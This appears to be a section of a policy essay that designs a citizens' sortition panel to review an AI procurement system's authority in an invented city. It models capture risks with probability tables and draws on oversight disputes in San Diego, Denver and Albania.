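*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) notes that larger citizens' panels cost more and are harder to organise, and that jury practice gives little guidance on the best size. The city considered a panel of 25. If 40% of the pool favours the system whatever its record, those supporters have about a 15% chance of holding a majority on a panel of 25, compared with 27% on a panel of nine. Requiring six votes for renewal instead of five on a panel of nine lowers the chance that they can renew the system on their own to about 10%, at no extra cost.

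A higher threshold also helps the system's opponents. Suppose another 20% of the pool would vote against any AI system. The table compares the two errors on a panel of nine randomly chosen members.

| Votes needed to renew | Chance that friends alone can renew | Chance that opponents alone can block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 26.2% |

The city chooses six votes, which keeps both risks under 10%. Seven would suit a city that would find it very hard to undo a bad renewal, for example because it had dismissed its procurement staff.

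### Nine-year terms and successive reviews

Members serve one nine-year term and cannot serve again. The nine original members draw lots for terms of one to nine years, so one seat falls vacant each year. The alternative of a new panel for each review was rejected because it would be fully exposed to the pool's opinions from the start.

For the calculation, suppose that none of the original members favours the system but 40% of the pool does from the first day of the mandate. By the first review the auditor has refilled three seats, so the system has at most three friends and cannot have a majority. By the second review six seats have changed. The chance that at least five of the six new members are friends is

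6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶ = 3.7% + 0.4% = 4.1%

By the third review all nine seats have changed.

| Review | Seats refilled | Five votes to renew | Six votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after 3 years | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, after 6 years | 6 | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Third, after 9 years | 9 | 26.7% | 9.9% | 2.5% |

The figures in each column overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice. Members who joined before the second review are still on the panel at the third, so if friends control the panel at the second review, they still control it at the third, and the 26.7% already includes those cases. The risk stays at 26.7% for every later review. Staggered terms therefore protect the first two reviews well but do not protect later ones, while the higher voting threshold helps at every review.

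The assumption about the original members is generous, because some people like the idea of automated purchasing before any company has contacted them. If the original nine came from a pool that was already 40% friendly, the risk at all three reviews would be the figure in the bottom row.

The model also leaves out members who are persuaded by the evidence. A member who votes to renew because the city now pays less for its ambulances is doing the job properly. If many of the 40% are like this, the table overstates the danger.

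Other omissions make the table too optimistic. Sitting members can come to favor the system, and nine years gives the operator plenty of time to win them over. If each of the six remaining original members has a 10% chance of changing sides by the first review, the chance of a friendly majority at that review rises from zero to 1.2%, or to 0.1% if renewal requires six votes.

The pool may change more than the members do. Suppose friends make up 40% of it in the first three years, 50% in the next three and 60% after that, as more local firms and officials come to depend on the system. The chance of a friendly majority at the third review is then 50%, and the chance of six friendly votes is 25%. These figures assume that members vote independently, but members may influence one another or rely on the same adviser.

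### Dismissal, vacancies and money

Three retired judges from outside the city must confirm misconduct or incapacity before a member loses a seat, and the member keeps full pay and access to records until the judges decide. The city rejected letting the mayor dismiss members for cause, because the mayor could remove a member before the cause had been proven.

Vacancies can weaken a review. In San Diego, three-quarters of voters approved a commission in 2020 to investigate police misconduct, but it lacked a quorum for years, according to KPBS's *San Diego responds to grand jury report on police oversight commission* (2026). In the invented city, the auditor draws three alternates along with the nine members, and an alternate automatically replaces any member who leaves, rather than the council appointing a replacement.

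The timing of the alternates' draw affects the risk of capture. If three original members resigned early and the auditor replaced them from the current pool, six seats would have changed by the first review instead of three, and the panel would face the risks of the second review three years early. An operator could gain from such resignations without choosing any of the replacements. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) treats having to pick alternates before knowing who will drop out as a difficulty for organisers of citizens' assemblies, but here it is an advantage. If each member has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, three alternates are enough in about 99% of years, and the auditor can refill the list at the next annual draw.

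The city pays for three years of reviews in advance, into an account that the state auditor holds. At $1.2 million a year, the panel would cost about 0.24% of the city's spending on purchases. The city rejected an annual grant because the council could cut it after a critical report. It also rejected a fee based on the value of the contracts the system awards, because the panel would lose money by ending the system's authority.

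### Staff, tools and amendment

The panel hires its own staff and two technical advisers with opposing views. Any AI tool it uses must come from a developer other than the operator and its suppliers, with a training history the panel can inspect, because related models tend to favour each other's work. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse when their main assumptions stop being true. The city therefore requires a new technical audit whenever the operator replaces the underlying model, even in the middle of a term.

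The panel must have working access to records before the mandate begins. Six years after the vote, San Diego's police commission still cannot investigate many complaints independently, because the mayor and the police officers' union are negotiating its procedures. It also has no direct access to the software that holds the investigation files. KPBS reports that the police share documents through an online folder instead because, they say, the software cannot hide the parts that state law makes confidential. That may be true, but it lets the police choose which files the commission sees. The invented city gives the system no authority until the panel's staff have tested their own access to every tender, bid and score.

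Nine residents will understand less about the system than the operator does. Courts that review expert agencies have a similar problem. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that courts partly make up for it by checking whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. The system must therefore record its reasons when it awards a contract, and may not supply them afterwards. An AI system's written reasons may still differ from whatever produced its decision, so members also need to look at results.

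To do that, they examine 200 contracts that the auditor selects at random, or about 22 each. If 2% of the system's contracts have a serious fault, the sample has a 98% chance of containing at least one. If the operator chose the examples, as it would probably prefer, they could all be good ones.

All these rules go into the city's charter rather than an ordinary city law, which the council could amend by a simple majority. Changing the rules takes a referendum and the state auditor's consent, and no change takes effect until after the next review.

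### A test for a suspicious draw

Suppose that 30% of the pool has ties to the operator in the public register. In a fair draw of nine people, the chance that seven or more have such ties is

36 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7² + 9 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7 + 0.3⁹ = 0.43%

or about one in 233.

Under the charter, this result triggers an inquiry, and the panel makes no renewal decision until the inquiry ends. Outside experts repeat the draw from the published list and lottery numbers, and check the list against the court's invitations and replies. If they find an error or tampering, the auditor corrects the list and draws again. Otherwise the members keep their seats, because an official who could cancel a draw just for looking odd could keep cancelling until they got a panel they preferred.

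A fair draw has a 0.43% chance of producing such a panel, but the chance that a panel like this came from a fair draw also depends on how common rigging is. If one draw in 1,000 is rigged and every rigged draw triggers an alarm, only about 19% of alarms come from rigged draws. If one in 100 is rigged, about 70% do. If 200 cities each hold one fair draw, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%.

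The test also misses a lot. Someone who can rig the draw needs only six friends on the panel, and six or more people with ties appear in 2.5% of fair draws. They could also pick friends with no registered tie. If the operator has instead filled the pool with its supporters, the draw will be fair and the test will find nothing.

If nobody agrees on a test in advance, officials can argue afterward about which results to count, as a New Jersey case shows. Officials in Essex County drew capsules from a box to decide which party got the best line on the ballot, and Democrats won 40 times out of 41. The odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 50 billion, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985). The county clerk, a Democrat, preferred to count only the draws he had made himself since 1968. He had drawn the Democrats first in all 14, which would happen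 by chance once in 16,384 times.

The judges could not accept chance as an explanation, but they had no proof of fraud and the election was already over, so they left the result alone. They listed improvements, such as assembling the capsules in front of witnesses, and urged the parties to settle such matters before a draw. One judge wanted to make the improvements compulsory and feared that the mild response would encourage abuse. Nearly 40 years later, a Republican brought an almost identical complaint in the same county, as Raw Story's *Republican sues over ‘statistical impossibility’ of NJ Democrats’ winning streak* reports.

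No single draw in Essex County looked strange, because each party had an even chance of winning it. Nor would it look strange if one of the panel's annual draws picked a member with ties. The auditor should therefore apply the test every year to the nine most recent draws, and the charter should fix that number so that nobody can pick a more convenient period afterwards.

### The design against the historical levers

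The table shows how the design fares against the eight methods officeholders have used to change their reviewers, and against a ninth method that does not change them.

| Lever | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the electorate | The county court keeps the jury list, and the charter fixes who is eligible | The system's friends may accept invitations more often |
| Change who appoints | Nobody appoints members, because a public lottery chooses them | Whoever manages the invitations could lose some of the replies |
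| Add or cut seats | The charter fixes nine seats and six votes | A charter amendment could help the system at later reviews |
| Shorten terms | New rules on terms do not apply to sitting members | Officials or employers can press members to resign |
| Dismiss members | Outside judges must confirm the cause, and pay and access continue | Even a failed accusation can wear a member down |
| Leave seats vacant | Alternates take over automatically | More members may leave than there are alternates |
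| Withhold funds or a quorum | The auditor holds three years' money, and friends who boycott cannot stop the authority from lapsing | Four opponents can end the authority by staying away |
| Rewrite the founding rules | Voters and the state auditor must both agree | A popular system could win over both |
| Keep the system running without a renewal | The auditor cancels its access to the contract software | Officials can redescribe its decisions as advice |

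This design gives the state auditor too many jobs. The office runs the draw, holds the money, controls the system's access and can block amendments. Many US states elect their auditors, so a party can control the office, as in North Carolina. The public lottery limits what a biased auditor could do to the draw, but the other jobs depend on trusting the auditor. A designer should divide them, for example by having the county court hold the money and a second state agency control access.

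### Officials who depend on the system

The officials who use the system are the hardest opponents to design against. A mayor may have promised savings from it, and department heads may have moved their purchasing staff to other work. They may sincerely think the panel is about to make a mistake. They also hold public powers that the operator lacks.

San Diego's review of police technology shows that officials can put off oversight for years without replacing any reviewers. A law of August 2022 gave city departments one year to submit their surveillance tools to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and then to the council for approval. Eleven months later, no existing tool had reached the council, and the council extended the deadline to September 2026, according to KPBS (2023).

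In January 2024 the council exempted police databases and fixed security cameras from review, in one of a series of amendments that came largely from Mayor Todd Gloria. His office also wanted to cut the board's time for each review from 90 days to 60, but the council refused after board members called that unworkable (KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024)). By then one of the board's seats had long been empty, and only one technology had completed the process, which took eight months (The San Diego Union-Tribune, 2024).

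The mayor's side fairly complained that the law defined surveillance technology too broadly. The city's first list had more than 300 items, including Google Maps and newsletter software. An honest official would have wanted some amendments. But the same amendments gave the board less to review, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether an official wanted to fix the law or avoid oversight.

San Diego's council did eventually withdraw a tool's authorisation through its annual review. In October 2026 Gloria was still defending the city's automated licence plate readers. He could have vetoed a ban, and the council would have needed six votes to override him (KPBS, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, 2026). Then news broke that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation.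 The police deny misuse. On 16 November, five months after a majority had voted to continue the contract, the council unanimously withdrew the authorisation, and Gloria said he would not veto the decision. The cameras are still in place because they are attached to streetlights under a different contract, and the city has not yet agreed with the supplier, Flock Safety, on removing them (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026).

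Denver's mayor kept a similar system running after the council voted against it. In May 2025 the council voted 12–0 to reject a contract extension for 111 Flock cameras, after the mayor's office had withdrawn its own proposal, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). The mayor's office left the cameras up and that summer signed a new contract for just under $500,000, the threshold for council approval. In October it added five months at no cost, which also needed no vote (Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*). A council member told CBS News that the task force created to oversee surveillance had not heard about the new terms.

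The mayor's office credited the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles, and it had negotiated a $100,000 penalty for each time Flock shared the city's data with federal agencies. Flock's cameras came down when the contract ended in March 2026, and the council agreed to a new contract for similar technology, according to The Denver Gazette (2026). The May 2025 vote therefore changed the terms and timing more than it changed the city's use of the technology.

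El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has argued that technology has no friends and does not accept coffees. His argument covers only the software, because the people around it can have friends. Prosecutors' allegations against the heads of the agency that built Diella, and six other people, range from rigging tenders to kidnapping a technology businessman. Rama's argument has this limit even if all of the accused are innocent.

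Albania's government also says that in its new purchasing model, technology supports every step while people make the decisions (Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). That may be accurate in Albania, but officials in the invented city could use the same description to remove the system from the panel's review without changing what it does.

The city adds four rules to deal with these tactics:

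- The authority ends on its due date, and no official may extend it for any period or at any price. The system needs a digital key to issue contracts, and the auditor cancels the key unless six members have signed a renewal.
- The panel's power depends on what the system does, whatever officials call it. If staff accept at least 90% of its recommendations unchanged, it counts as having authority and needs a renewal.
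- City staff handle a random tenth of all purchases themselves. This keeps them able to take over, so officials depend less on the system. It also gives the panel a fair comparison of prices and complaints.
- The council may end the system's authority at any time but may not prolong it.

The last rule partly answers the objection that elected officials should not have to obey nine unelected people. Officials can still stop the system themselves, and need the panel only to keep it running. But the rule also helps dishonest officials. A city might adopt automated purchasing because its politicians had been steering contracts to friends, and those politicians would gladly switch it off. The city could ask the council to publish its reasons and wait 60 days before stopping the system, but this would also keep a harmful system running for 60 days.

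These rules make it harder for officials to act alone or unnoticed, but they can't stop officials who have public support. If the system's allies persuade voters and the state auditor, they can lawfully abolish the panel after the next review. By then thousands of residents may work for firms the system chose, and those residents would be voting partly on their own jobs. A statewide referendum would dilute that interest, but it would also let people who never use the city's services decide how the city buys them.

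### Costs of the design

Nobody can vote out a member of this panel. Members must publish their reasons, and a court can check whether they followed the procedure, but residents who think a decision was foolish can only wait or change the charter.

A bad panel also takes a long time to improve. Suppose that seven of the nine original members turn out to be friends of the system. In an average year 0.78 friends leave and 0.4 arrive, so the expected number falls by about 0.38 a year. At that rate it takes a little over five years to reach five, one short of the votes needed for renewal. The council can limit the damage from a friendly panel by ending the system's authority, but nobody can overrule a hostile panel, so four stubborn opponents could deprive the city of a good system for years.

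The panel also loses expertise. Experienced buyers would notice some faults in a tender that residents would miss, and advisers, audits and long terms only partly make up for this. But few people with jobs and children will commit to nine years, even for part-time work, so the pool may lean towards retired people and enthusiasts. Three-year terms would attract a wider range of people, but all nine seats would then change before the first review, and the chance that friends could renew the system's authority by themselves would rise from zero to about 10%.
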